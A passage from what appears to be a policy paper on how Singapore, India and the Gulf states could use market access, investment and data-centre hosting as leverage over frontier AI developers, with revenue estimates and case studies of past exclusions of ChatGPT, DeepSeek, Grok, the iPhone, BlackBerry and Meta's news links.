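| 8 percent (should fail) | 93 percent | 87 percent |

If twelve good models or versions a year are tested once each, the probability of at least one wrongful suspension is nearly 40 percent. Requiring a second failed test before suspension lowers that probability to about 2 percent, but raises the share of bad models that escape suspension from 7 percent to 13 percent. That trade-off seems fair for a rule that can stop work at every bank in the country.

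Repeating a test does not help if it measures the wrong thing. A sensible trigger has to concern harm that a bank's own use of a model can cause. If MAS had set its trigger at strong results in cyber attack simulations, the rule might have covered GPT-5.5 as well as Mythos Preview. In that case, banks would have lost two useful models without the rule taking either away from attackers. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* records the sceptics' point that the two models scored about equally on a range of cyber benchmarks and that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. The absence of a catastrophe over a few months proves little, since safeguards may have held or attackers may have been slow.

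Under this rule, submitting a model for testing can cost a developer money. In the example, if there is a 10 percent chance that the institute publishes a failure and a suspension lasts six months, each submission costs the developer an expected $1 million, so it would be cheaper to stop giving the institute access. The institute would anticipate this and might soften its reports or keep them private to preserve its access to unreleased models, which would harm everyone who depends on its work.

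MAS could treat a missing test like a failed one, so that a bank could use a model for this work only if an institute had tested it recently. Refusing a test would then have the same consequence for the developer as failing it. But the institute would need enough staff to test every model that banks want to use, including each important update, and small suppliers could wait months for their turn. A simpler option is to base the rule on findings that need no special access. An institute can test for prompt injection through an ordinary account, and where the developer's terms forbid such attacks, banks could ask for a contract clause that lets the institute test through the banks' accounts. Such a rule would still work if a developer refused to cooperate, unlike a rule about what a model can do with its safeguards off.

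Some banks could replace a suspended model within days. Others may have built it into fraud checks or the search for flaws in their own software, and may not find another that works as well. UK Finance, summarising the Bank of England's stability report, notes that a precautionary shutdown of a shared service could disrupt many firms at once. MAS would then have to choose between tolerating a known flaw and causing immediate disruption, and it would probably grant exemptions.

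Exemptions undo most of the rule's gains because they make suspension less likely again. The chance of suspension falls most for the best model, whose developer has the least to fear from competitors. MAS could keep some pressure on the developer by allowing only limited use, for example by requiring a member of staff to read each document before the model does. This would make the model less useful and give the bank a reason to complain to the developer.

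Every model might also fail. Prompt injection is a weakness of language models in general, so a strict limit could suspend all of them. The banks would have to go back to having staff read the letters, which is slow but possible, since they did it until recently. The first developer to fix its model could win the whole market until the others caught up, so Singapore's limit would push developers to compete to fix the flaw. But if no developer could get below 5 percent, the banks would ask MAS to raise the limit, and the developers would only have to wait for the change.

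## How much the Singaporean, Indian and Gulf markets are worth to developers

A developer that refuses a demand from Singapore and waits for the rule to change loses what it would have earned there in the meantime. The third premise holds only if that loss, multiplied by the chance of exclusion, is greater than the cost of complying. No frontier developer appears to publish its revenue from Singapore, India or the Gulf states, so outsiders have to estimate it from company accounts, usage reports and the size of each economy.

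### What the accounts disclose

The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which filed a public prospectus for a stock market listing on 26 October 2026. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that an earlier confidential draft put the company's 2025 revenue at nearly $4.6 billion and the American share at almost two-thirds. Customers outside the United States therefore spent about $1.6 billion.

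The public version of Anthropic's IPO filing contains nothing specific about operations or customers in India, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). American accounting rules require a company to report its revenue from any single foreign country where the amount is material, and many companies treat 10 percent of sales as the threshold. Anthropic's revenue from India is probably below that threshold.

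OpenAI has not published comparable accounts, and its executives expect to list the company in early 2027. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion in September 2026, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026). Investors had estimated $70 billion because they applied a growth rate to the wrong starting figure. A market with 1 percent of OpenAI's sales would bring in about $500 million a year, one-fortieth of that $20 billion error, so any estimate for a single country is bound to be rough.

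Google's parent company, Alphabet, reports revenue for whole regions and does not separate Gemini's revenue from advertising revenue. Asia and the Pacific provided about 16 percent of its revenue in 2024. Google has more at stake in India than its rivals because it also earns money there from search, YouTube and Android phones. A threat to exclude Gemini alone would put little of that at risk, but Google might give way to avoid a wider dispute with the government.

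### Many users in India, heavy use in Singapore

India has more ChatGPT users than any country except the United States. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in February 2026 that 100 million Indians used it every week, roughly a ninth of the worldwide total. Few of them pay much. Appfigures, a firm that tracks app sales, estimates that Indians downloaded the ChatGPT app about 29 million times over ninety days in mid-2025 but spent only $3.6 million in it. The spending figure excludes subscriptions bought on the website and contracts with businesses.

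Developers have cut their prices in India to attract more users. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced a plan at 399 rupees a month, a little over $4, and that November it began giving new subscribers a free year. Google offered customers of Jio, India's largest mobile operator, eighteen free months of a paid Gemini plan.

If 5 percent of OpenAI's 100 million Indian users eventually paid 399 rupees a month, the company would earn about $260 million a year, or half a percent of its annualised revenue. The 5 percent is hypothetical. To earn as much in Singapore, OpenAI would need 1.1 million people paying $20 a month, nearly a fifth of the population.

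Business contracts matter more than either group of subscribers. Sostav's *OpenAI будет готова к выходу на IPO в 2027 году* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company now gets most of its revenue from corporate customers. An Indian software company with thousands of programmers may therefore be worth more to OpenAI than a million students on free plans.

Anthropic's usage report of September 2025 found that, relative to working-age population, people in Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as the world average, while people in India used it about a quarter as much as that average. Because of its large population, India still accounted for 7.2 percent of all Claude use, compared with roughly half a percent for Singapore and 21.6 percent for the United States. Microsoft estimated that 64 percent of working-age people in the Emirates and 61 percent in Singapore used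 generative AI in late 2025, compared with about 16 percent in India.

These country figures cover the Claude app, whose subscriptions earned Anthropic $789 million in 2025. Customers who pay by usage, many of them software companies, spent about $3.8 billion. The app figures can still give a rough estimate of each market's share of sales if business spending follows a similar pattern. A second estimate divides the non-American third of sales among other countries in proportion to the size of their economies, excluding China, where Anthropic does not sell.

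| Market | Share of Anthropic's sales, by size of economy | Share, by use of Claude | Sales a year at the pace of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 2 percent | 3 percent | $1.6 billion to $2.5 billion |
| Singapore | 0.3 percent | 0.2 percent, or 1.5 percent if users spend like Americans | $0.2 billion to $1.2 billion |
| Six Gulf monarchies | 1.2 percent | No estimate | About $1 billion |

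The usage-based estimate for India is probably too high, because it assumes that Indians spend as much per unit of use as Europeans and Japanese do. India's share doesn't seem to be rising quickly. In February 2026 Anthropic said its revenue run rate in India had doubled since October, but its worldwide run rate had roughly doubled over the same months.

Even a company's own accounts may not clearly show how much of its revenue depends on Singapore. In the year to January 2025, the chip designer Nvidia attributed 18 percent of its revenue to Singapore because customers had their invoices sent there, but it shipped less than 2 percent of its products to the country. If a multinational buys Claude through its Singapore office for staff in Jakarta and Sydney, Anthropic would lose little of that revenue if Singapore banned Claude, because the customer could have the invoice sent elsewhere.

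A few corporate customers are worth more to Anthropic than any of these countries. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026), in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*, report that five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is an average of 5 percent each, so losing one of them would probably hurt Anthropic more than losing the whole Indian market.

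### Two to three days of growth

Anthropic said in late May 2026 that its run-rate revenue had passed $47 billion earlier that month, and a source told Reuters that it had topped $65 billion by the end of July. Companies typically calculate run rate, a projection of current sales over a full year, by multiplying the latest month's revenue by twelve (Willison, 2026).

A market worth 1 percent of the July figure would contribute $650 million. From May to July, Anthropic's run rate grew by between $200 million and $290 million a day, depending on when in May it passed $47 billion. At that pace, two to three days of growth would have made up for losing such a market.

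More recent figures come from NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*, which puts the run rate at about $71 billion on 30 September and $81 billion a month later:

| Period in 2026 | Run rate at start and end | Days of growth equal to 1 percent of sales |
|---|---|---|
| May to July | $47 billion to $65 billion | 2 to 3 |
| August and September | $65 billion to $71 billion | About 7 |
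| October | $71 billion to $81 billion | About 2.5 |

Even at the slowest of these rates, investors looking at total sales would hardly notice that Anthropic had left Singapore. But its American sales would have grown anyway, so giving up 1 percent of its market would still leave it with less profit than if it had stayed, in that year and in later ones. That lost profit is *V* in the bargaining condition, however fast sales grow elsewhere.

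Run rate also measures sales, not profit. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion but an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026. In the previous quarter, it made an operating profit of $974 million on revenue of $11.6 billion.

The third-quarter expenses included $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations. Excluding those charges and stock-based pay, Anthropic reported an operating margin of 15 percent. At that margin, a market that supplied 1 percent of an $81 billion run rate would yield about $120 million a year in operating profit. This is probably less than *V*, because it is calculated after subtracting a share of training costs.

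The fees that cloud companies keep for selling Claude reduce *V*. In the first half of 2026, 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue came through Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds (Alba, Torrence and Day, 2026, *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue*). Reuters calculated that the platforms kept about 16 cents of each dollar in 2025. That share may since have risen, because fees to sales partners grew by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, about a third of cloud sales in that period. Some of that money may have gone to other partners.

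If Anthropic kept 37 cents of each extra dollar of sales after fees and the cost of running the model, a market with 1 percent of its sales would be worth $300 million a year. The 37 cents is a guess, but it makes the hypothetical market used so far a reasonable stand-in for the Gulf or, on the higher estimate, for Singapore. India might be worth two or three times as much. Any of the three could plausibly get documents from Anthropic, and India could get a local version if it made a credible threat.

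### When computing capacity is short

A developer with too few chips to serve everyone can make up for a lost market by using the freed chips to serve customers elsewhere. If Anthropic stopped serving Singapore, it could serve customers who would otherwise have had to wait. Unlike ordinary growth, those sales would not have happened as soon if it had stayed, so it would lose only the difference between what the two groups pay.

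Anthropic was short of computing capacity in 2026. It attributed most of its third-quarter loss to computing bought under short-term contracts, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals. The operating loss was $567m, and the short-term computing cost $5bn (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A company in this position that was excluded from a market could buy less of its most expensive computing, even if no other customer wanted the freed capacity.

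Suppose the invented market brings in $800 million in sales. Computing for it costs $400 million at long-term prices and other services cost $100 million, leaving $300 million in profit. If computing costs 50 percent more at short-term prices, leaving the market saves the developer $600 million in computing, and the profit at stake falls to $100 million. With a 20 percent chance of exclusion, the expected loss from refusing is $20 million. The developer still provides documents, which cost $15 million in total, but refuses the local version, which costs $50 million.

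Two things limit this effect. First, people in India and Singapore work while most Americans sleep, so some of the machine time freed by dropping them would fall at hours when American customers do not need it. Second, Anthropic seems to be competing for customers as well as chips. According to Nolan, price cuts on new models and contractual discounts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

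The shortage may also be temporary. By its November filing, Anthropic had committed to spending about $901 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, with half due by the end of 2030. It must pay for some of this capacity whether or not it uses it. If its new data centres open faster than demand grows, losing a market would save it almost nothing on computing, and *V* would approach the market's full sales. India would then have more leverage over Anthropic than it does now, even with the same number of customers.

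### Reasons to expect more leverage

Present sales understate what a market is worth if the developer expects it to grow. If the profit at stake were $300 million this year and doubled in each of the next two, the three-year total would be $2.1 billion. A developer excluded for all three years would lose seven times as much as in the one-year example. To avoid that loss, it would even delay a worldwide release at a cost of $2.01 billion, but only if it thought the chance of a three-year exclusion was above 95 percent. Few governments could make such a threat believable, and the cost of delay would probably also grow with the company.

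OpenAI and Google have given away months of service in India despite the computing costs, which suggests that they expect to earn a good deal from the country later. A dispute with India would put that revenue at risk.

Developers also want India's programmers as users, since India has one of the largest programmer communities in the world. Nearly half of Claude's use in India is for computing and mathematical tasks. Programmers who learn to work with one company's tools may later choose them for their employers, including employers abroad. A developer excluded from India could therefore lose sales in other countries, though programmers could switch tools fairly easily during the exclusion.

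India's languages also attract developers. Developers can use conversations in Marathi or Telugu to find where their models make mistakes, and public text in many Indian languages is scarce compared with English. A government that controlled access to recordings, court records or school materials could ask for something in return. It would have much less influence over individual engineers, who can work for a foreign company or move abroad.

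Singapore may be worth more to developers than its own sales suggest, because it is a regional centre. OpenAI opened its Asia-Pacific hub there in 2024, and banks based in Singapore buy software for branches across Southeast Asia. About 250 customers each brought Anthropic at least $10 million over the previous year, according to NDTV Profit. If some of them have their regional headquarters in Singapore, a decision by the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) could affect contracts in several countries. But a developer could move a sales office to Tokyo or Sydney at modest cost, and a regional bank might keep using a model in Jakarta even if MAS restricted it in Singapore.

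Competition is the most persuasive reason to expect more leverage. In November 2025 AI Singapore, a national research programme, released a version of its Southeast Asian language model built on Alibaba's Qwen, after building earlier versions on models from Meta and Google. If an American developer left Singapore, local firms would have a usable Chinese alternative. This makes a threat to exclude the American model more credible, and the developer would have to worry about losing its customers permanently. Its rivals could also spend the revenue from those customers on their own models.

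### Gulf money and electricity

The Gulf states can influence developers by funding them and supplying them with computing power, as well as through the developers' sales in the Gulf. If a fund in Abu Dhabi refuses to invest in a developer, the developer loses that money whether or not anyone in Abu Dhabi uses its model.

MGX, an Emirati technology investor, took part in Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026 and its $65 billion round in May, according to The National's *Anthropic reports $17bn in Q3 revenue before supersized IPO* (2026). MGX has also invested in OpenAI and was one of the first backers of Stargate, OpenAI's US data centre venture. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined an Anthropic round in September 2025.

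In a memo to staff that *Wired* published in July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for seeking Gulf money but acknowledged that it could benefit authoritarian rulers. He wanted investors who would have no say in the company, but warned that they could still gain soft power because the prospect of more money in later funding rounds would make their requests harder to refuse. That prospect better explains how capital could produce leverage than a threat to sell shares does, since a developer keeps the money it has already raised.

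Anthropic now depends less on any one investor. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September 2026. In November it was trying to raise up to $64 billion from a share sale and another $26 billion from companies such as Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, according to Business Today's *Anthropic’s record breaking $90 billion IPO is already oversubscribed several times over* (2026). If MGX did not invest, Anthropic could probably sell those shares to someone else.

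Shareholders would also struggle to outvote the company's founders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. A trust with no financial interest in Anthropic generally elects the majority of the board. A Gulf fund could still ask for promises in a private contract before investing, but it could not expect to impose them later by shareholder vote.

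Electricity and data centres may give the Gulf more leverage than money does, at least over OpenAI. G42 is building Stargate UAE, a data centre with a planned capacity of 1 gigawatt, on a campus in Abu Dhabi planned for 5 gigawatts. The data centre's first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. OpenAI said it had about 1.9 gigawatts of computing in 2025, when its annualised revenue passed $20 billion, so each gigawatt supported roughly $10 billion in annual sales. At that ratio, the first 200 megawatts could support about $2 billion a year, which is probably more than ten times what OpenAI earns from Emirati customers if its sales are spread across countries roughly as Anthropic's are.

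A shortage of computing therefore weakens the leverage states have as customers, because developers can replace them more easily, and strengthens the leverage they have from hosting data centres, which become harder to replace. But OpenAI may not control all of Stargate UAE's capacity, and it has much larger projects elsewhere. Hosting data centres would give the Emirates little influence over Anthropic, whose largest computing contracts are with American companies, including at least $114.5 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon.

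Cutting OpenAI off would also hurt the Emirates badly. G42 is paying for the building, so Abu Dhabi would lose money too if the data centre sat idle, and other foreign companies would hesitate to put their machines there. Its chips come from the United States and need Washington's approval. The Emirati side had the most leverage before construction began, when OpenAI still wanted the site and G42 could spend its money on something else.

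No published agreement shows a Gulf state using its capital or electricity to demand safety tests, a safer product or a slower release. The governments appear to have wanted a financial return, advanced chips, access to the models and a place in the AI industry. The only prominent safety and security conditions were in Microsoft's deal with G42, and they bound G42, the Emirati company. Private contracts could contain safety conditions on developers, but a government that had obtained such a concession from OpenAI would have good reason to announce it.

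Gulf investors also have a reason not to ask for the most ambitious changes. If MGX owns shares in a developer that postpones a profitable model, the shares lose value. But a demand for Arabic safety tests, or for notice of serious incidents involving models that run in Abu Dhabi, would cost an investor almost nothing. The Emirates could make such a demand when they negotiate the next phase of the campus.

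### Ten markets together

Several small markets could make a joint demand to become worth more to a developer. If ten states like the invented one did so, they would raise *V* from $300 million to $3 billion. The developer would then accept the $2 billion delay, with its $10 million risk of imitation, if it thought the chance of exclusion was above about 67 percent. For less costly demands, the necessary chance falls a long way:

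| Demand | Chance of exclusion needed with one market | With ten markets making the same demand |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 5 percent | 0.5 percent |
| Separate version | 17 percent | 1.7 percent |
| Delay of a worldwide release | Impossible | 67 percent |

The table assumes that one set of documents, or one separate version, satisfies all ten states. If each state wanted its own version, the developer would pay $40 million ten times, and pooling would give the states hardly any advantage over bargaining alone. It therefore matters as much that the states agree on a common demand as that they combine their sales.

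Singapore, India and the six Gulf monarchies would not be enough by themselves to influence release decisions. They provide an estimated 3 to 6 percent of Anthropic's sales, which would put *V* between about $1 billion and $1.7 billion. Even if Anthropic were certain to be excluded from all of them, it would lose less than it would from the delay in the invented example. The European Union, with perhaps 10 percent of sales, is worth roughly as much as the ten markets in that example combined. To have that influence, a coalition would need the European Union, or most of the other large economies outside the United States and China.

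A coalition that demanded a delay would also give each member a reason to drop out, because the delay would protect every country, including those that kept buying the model. If exclusion were certain, seven of the ten states would be enough to make the developer agree, so up to three could leave and still benefit. Each government would like to be one of the three, because its banks would keep the best model and it would avoid a quarrel with the developer. If four left, the threat would fail. The developer could encourage members to leave by offering discounts or a new office, and Stanford's workshop memo predicts that Washington would offer separate deals as well.

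States have found joint purchasing easier when only the members benefit. The Gulf monarchies have bought medicines together since the 1970s to get lower prices, and a country that leaves such an arrangement loses its discount. A joint AI contract could work the same way if only members received the developer's test results or early notice of updates. The plan Brookings published, in which middle powers commit to buying from one another's suppliers, is harder to sustain because a ministry may have to accept a weaker product to support a foreign company.

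Governments have made more progress on common tests than on joint purchasing. An international network of safety institutes began work in November 2024, with members including Singapore, Japan, South Korea and Kenya but not India or any Gulf state. In an exercise led by Singapore, institutes tested models in ten languages, including Malay, Swahili and Telugu. Anyone could download the models' weights, so the institutes did not need a developer's consent. Joint tests spread the work and could give several regulators the same evidence, but the network has no agreement to exclude a model that does badly.

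The members could add a modest purchasing condition without giving up control of their markets. Each government would buy a model only if the developer had supplied one standard report, like the evaluation summary Joel Christoph proposed for Europe, with results in the members' languages. The developer would need to write only one report for all the members. Two or three states could begin on their own, since each would benefit from the first report, whereas a coalition to delay a release would achieve nothing until at least seven had joined.

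## What foreign technology firms did when mid-sized markets shut them out

Sales figures help estimate what a developer would lose by leaving a market, but not whether the state would shut it out or how the developer would respond. A few governments have tried shutting out AI products. Italy and South Korea acted against ChatGPT and DeepSeek over personal data, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Older disputes over phones, encrypted messages and news links are also useful, because some of the demands were more expensive to meet and one firm refused.

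### Four weeks without ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, used an emergency power in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation to order OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' personal data. The Garante could not switch ChatGPT off, so OpenAI blocked Italian users itself. Sam Altman said the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy, but OpenAI still under review* (2023).

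The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set the conditions for lifting the ban. OpenAI had until 30 April to take seven measures. It had to explain how it used personal data to train its models, let people object to that use, and correct or delete false statements about them. It also had to stop citing its contract with users as the legal ground for training on their data, and ask users to confirm that they were adults. None of these measures required a different model. The Garante required several of the tools to be available "at least" to people connecting from Italy, so OpenAI did not have to offer them elsewhere.

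OpenAI restored ChatGPT in Italy on 28 April, after four weeks. *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators' privacy demands* (Chan, 2023) reports that the company gave users throughout the EU a form for objecting to training on their data. According to the Garante's statement, quoted by ANSA (2023), OpenAI also gave some of the new information to people outside Europe.

On 25 April OpenAI had released a more substantial change, a setting that let users keep their conversations out of training. Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, said the setting came from months of earlier work and had nothing to do with the ban (Dastin and Tong, 2023, *OpenAI rolls out 'incognito mode' on ChatGPT*). She had a reason to deny a link, because admitting one would have encouraged other regulators. But a company would struggle to design and test such a feature in under four weeks, so the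 ban more likely affected the launch date than the decision to build it.

Two further measures were due only after OpenAI had returned to Italy. One was a public information campaign in the Italian media, due by 15 May. The Garante later found that OpenAI had not carried it out, and in November 2024 fined the company €15 million for this and other alleged breaches. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026 (PPC Land, *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close*, 2026). By the time of the fine, authority over OpenAI had passed to Ireland, where the company had its European subsidiary. The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. Still, Italy had much more success with the measures that OpenAI had to complete before its return, and a state in the same position would be wise to ask for everything it wants before it lifts an exclusion.

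Italy is a poor proxy for Singapore or India because it was applying a law it shares with the rest of the EU. France and Spain had already begun their own inquiries into ChatGPT. If OpenAI had defied the Garante, it might have faced the same order there, so it stood to lose more than its Italian sales. Part of Italy's apparent leverage therefore came from the Brussels effect.

### DeepSeek in Seoul and in Rome

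In January 2025 the Italian and South Korean regulators both asked DeepSeek about its chatbot, and the company answered them very differently. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) compares the two cases.

DeepSeek told Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, that it had not entered the Italian market, had removed its app from the country's app stores, and was not subject to EU law. Its website still worked in Italy. On 30 January the Garante prohibited the company from processing Italians' data, and the ban was still in force a year later. DeepSeek admitted to South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission that it had overlooked Korean law when it launched its service worldwide. On 15 February it suspended new downloads in Korea on the commission's recommendation.

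The suspension was mild, since people who already had the app could keep using it and anyone could still use the service through a web browser, according to Associated Press' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025). Over the following weeks, DeepSeek appointed a Korean representative, added a setting that keeps users' text out of training, and introduced age checks. It also stopped sending users' text to Volcano Engine, a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The commission's final recommendation was not binding until DeepSeek accepted it, which gave it the force of an order, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025).

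DeepSeek app downloads resumed in Korea on 28 April, after a suspension of about ten weeks. An official said then that the commission had not yet verified whether the text sent to Volcano Engine had been deleted (Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*).

Most of these changes stayed in Korea. DeepSeek wrote separate privacy terms for the country, and Christakis and Raj found no setting to opt out of training in the version it offered in the EU. DeepSeek had fewer than 200 employees at the time, so making software treat users differently by country is evidently not very difficult, even for a small company.

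Christakis and Raj suggest that Korea did better because the commission had a record of severe penalties, Korean law had stricter rules on local representatives, and DeepSeek may have valued Korea more than any single European country. In Asia Business Daily's *Goh Hak-su, Head of the KBO Committee, "DeepSeek intends to comply* (2025), the commission's chairman reported that DeepSeek called the Korean market important, but a company asking to be let back in would say that anyway.

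The market's value is hard to express in money because the app was free. Associated Press cites an estimate that DeepSeek had 1.2 million Korean users in the fourth week of January, second only to ChatGPT. Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) reports that the commission counted about 50,000 users a day and thought DeepSeek might have sent the data of some 1.5 million people abroad. The 1.5 million figure is about 50,000 multiplied by the days in a month, so it probably counts many people more than once.

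A fourth explanation is that Korea asked for less. It let DeepSeek keep sending data abroad if the company had a legal basis, told users and let them refuse. In Germany, Berlin's data protection commissioner wanted the company to withdraw its app, stop the transfers to China, or prove that the data were as well protected there as in Europe. The German demand is much harder to meet for a firm whose servers are in China.

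Berlin also had to rely on two American companies, Apple and Google, to carry out its threat. When DeepSeek did not comply, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) notified both companies that the app was illegal content and asked them to consider blocking it in Germany. The companies had no dispute of their own with DeepSeek, and neither blocked the app.

DeepSeek kept growing during this period. Christakis and Raj cite a 960 percent increase in worldwide downloads in the nine months after it released its R1 model in January 2025, and large market shares in China, Russia and Belarus. Anyone in Rome or Berlin could also download R1's weights and run the model without the app.

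### Grok in Southeast Asia

Around the new year of 2026, users were asking Grok to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images, many of which appeared publicly on X, Musk's social network. Indonesia's communications ministry blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia's communications regulator did so a day later (Ang, 2026, *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk's Grok AI*). The Philippines followed within a week. These governments used general powers over illegal online content and needed no AI law. They also didn't need help from xAI, Grok's developer, because local internet providers could cut off access, though people could get around the blocks with a virtual private network.

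Indonesia let Grok return on 1 February, after three weeks, "on a conditional basis and under strict supervision", according to Reuters' *Indonesia lets Elon Musk’s Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026). X Corp, which runs the social network X, had given the ministry a written commitment listing stronger technical safeguards, limits on some features, tighter internal rules and procedures for handling incidents (MLex's *Indonesia to conditionally restore Grok access after X Corp compliance pledge* (2026)). Malaysia had probably lifted its block on 23 January (The Biggish's *Indonesia lifts Grok ban conditionally*).

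X changed Grok while the blocks were in place. On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer let any user, in any country, edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. It also said it would stop users from generating such images of real people in countries where they are illegal, so Grok's restrictions would vary by country.

Southeast Asia probably deserves only a small part of the credit for the worldwide change. X had already limited some image generation to paying subscribers on 9 January, a day before the first block. India's information technology ministry had sent X a formal notice on 2 January, and Indian officials later said that X had blocked about 3,500 posts and deleted 600 accounts. By the time of the worldwide change, authorities in Britain and California had also opened investigations. Business Today's *Indonesia restores access to Elon Musk's Grok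 under conditional approval* (2026) also mentions the global scrutiny.

Indonesia's own gain was the written commitment. The ministry can hold X Corp to it and block Grok again if the company breaks it. But the commitment required almost nothing of the company beyond what it had already done.

### More expensive demands

Indonesia had made a costlier demand of Apple. Its rules require smartphones to have 40 percent local content, a requirement that manufacturers can also meet by investing in training or research in the country. Apple had chosen to fund training academies and was about $10 million to $15 million short of its promised spending. In October 2024 the industry ministry confirmed that Apple could not sell the new iPhone 16. Apple offered to invest $10 million, then $100 million, and the ministry rejected both offers.

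The two sides signed an agreement in February 2025. Apple committed more than $300 million, including a research centre and production of accessories by its suppliers. The iPhone 16 went on sale on 11 April, almost seven months after its launch elsewhere. The ministry did not get the phone parts production it had wanted in Indonesia, but by shutting Apple out it secured commitments worth many times the original shortfall.

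Apple's decision fits the bargaining condition. By the ministry's count, the company sold nearly $2 billion worth of phones in Indonesia in 2023. At the gross margin of about 37 percent that Apple reports on its products, those sales would bring in roughly $700 million a year in gross profit. Apple did not change the phone, and a $300 million commitment is less than half of one year's gross profit. Some of that money also buys factories and research that Apple can use.

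**BlackBerry** is the case closest to the markets of most interest here, because the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and India all made demands of its Canadian maker, Research In Motion (RIM), in the summer of 2010. Their security services wanted to read encrypted messages that passed through servers abroad. The three governments had no direct power over RIM, but they licensed the mobile operators that carried the service and could order them to cut it off.

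Saudi Arabia blocked BlackBerry's messaging service for a few hours on 6 August, and four days later its regulator allowed the service to continue. The United Arab Emirates announced that it would suspend BlackBerry messages, e-mail and web browsing from 11 October, but called off the suspension three days before, saying that BlackBerry now complied with its rules. Neither side published the terms. India postponed its deadline several times while RIM, BlackBerry's maker, gave it a way to intercept consumer messages and later installed a server in Mumbai.

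The only demand RIM refused throughout was for access to corporate e-mail. It said each corporate customer created its own encryption keys, so RIM had none to hand over. To comply, it would have had to redesign a system that banks and governments around the world bought for its secrecy. The three countries together had a little over two million BlackBerry users, roughly 5 percent of the total. Those users were enough to get a local arrangement for consumer messages, but far too few to make RIM weaken its main product for everyone.

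**Canada's** Online News Act, which became law in June 2023, required the largest platforms to pay news publishers if they carried links to news. Rather than pay, Meta began removing news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada on 1 August. The government stopped advertising on both platforms, which was worth about C$10 million a year, but two years later users in Canada still could not see or share news there. Google threatened to remove news from its search engine too, but in November 2023 it agreed to pay C$100 million a year, well below the C$172 million that officials had estimated under their draft rules.

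Officials had put Meta's bill at only C$62 million, so the price alone doesn't explain why Meta refused and Google paid. News was a small part of what people looked at on Facebook, so Meta could drop it and keep its Canadian users and advertisers. Google couldn't drop news as easily, because its search engine would have been worse at its main job. Meta also had a reason to refuse that went beyond Canada, which had modelled its law on an Australian one from 2021. A second payment would have encouraged a third government to ask for one, and the bargaining condition counts this effect as the cost of imitation, *R*.

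An AI developer could respond as Meta did. If a state attaches a costly duty to one feature, such as image generation or answers about medicine, the developer can switch that feature off there and keep the rest of its business, losing only the profit that feature earns.

### The results side by side

| Case | Legal power | Length of exclusion | What the firm did | Level of change | Where it applied |
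|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | EU data protection law | Four weeks | Privacy notices, objection forms, age question | Documents and local version | Italy and the EU, some information beyond |
| DeepSeek in Italy, 2025 | EU data protection law | In force after a year | Removed its app, later added EU privacy terms | Documents | Europe |
| DeepSeek in South Korea, 2025 | Korean data protection law | Ten weeks, new downloads only | Training opt-out, age checks, fewer data transfers | Local version | Mostly Korea |
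| Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia, 2026 | Online content rules | Three weeks and about twelve days | Limits on sexualised images, written commitment | Documents, and worldwide product under wider pressure | Worldwide, with extra local blocks |
| iPhone 16 in Indonesia, 2024–25 | Local content rules | Nearly seven months | Investment | None | Indonesia |
| BlackBerry in India and the Gulf, from 2010 | Telecommunications licences | A few hours in Saudi Arabia, threats elsewhere | Access to consumer messages in India, Gulf terms secret | Local version in India | India, unknown in the Gulf |
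| News in Canada, Meta, 2023 | Online News Act | Meta withdrew news itself | Removed news | Local version, but not the one Canada wanted | Canada |
| News in Canada, Google, 2023 | Online News Act | None | C$100 million a year | None | Canada |

The third premise, that the market is worth more than the cost of complying, held in most of these cases because that cost was low. OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote notices and built forms. Apple's commitment was expensive in absolute terms but smaller than a year's profit in the country. In the two clearest refusals, RIM's over corporate e-mail and Meta's over news, the firm feared that complying would hurt its business in other countries.

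A firm could return quickly even without strong rivals in the market. Apple faced Samsung and several Chinese brands in Indonesia, and xAI's competitors were all still available there, so both firms risked losing customers for good. But OpenAI had hardly any strong competitors in Italy in April 2023 and came back just as quickly. During the ban, Italians could still use OpenAI's newest model through Microsoft's Bing.

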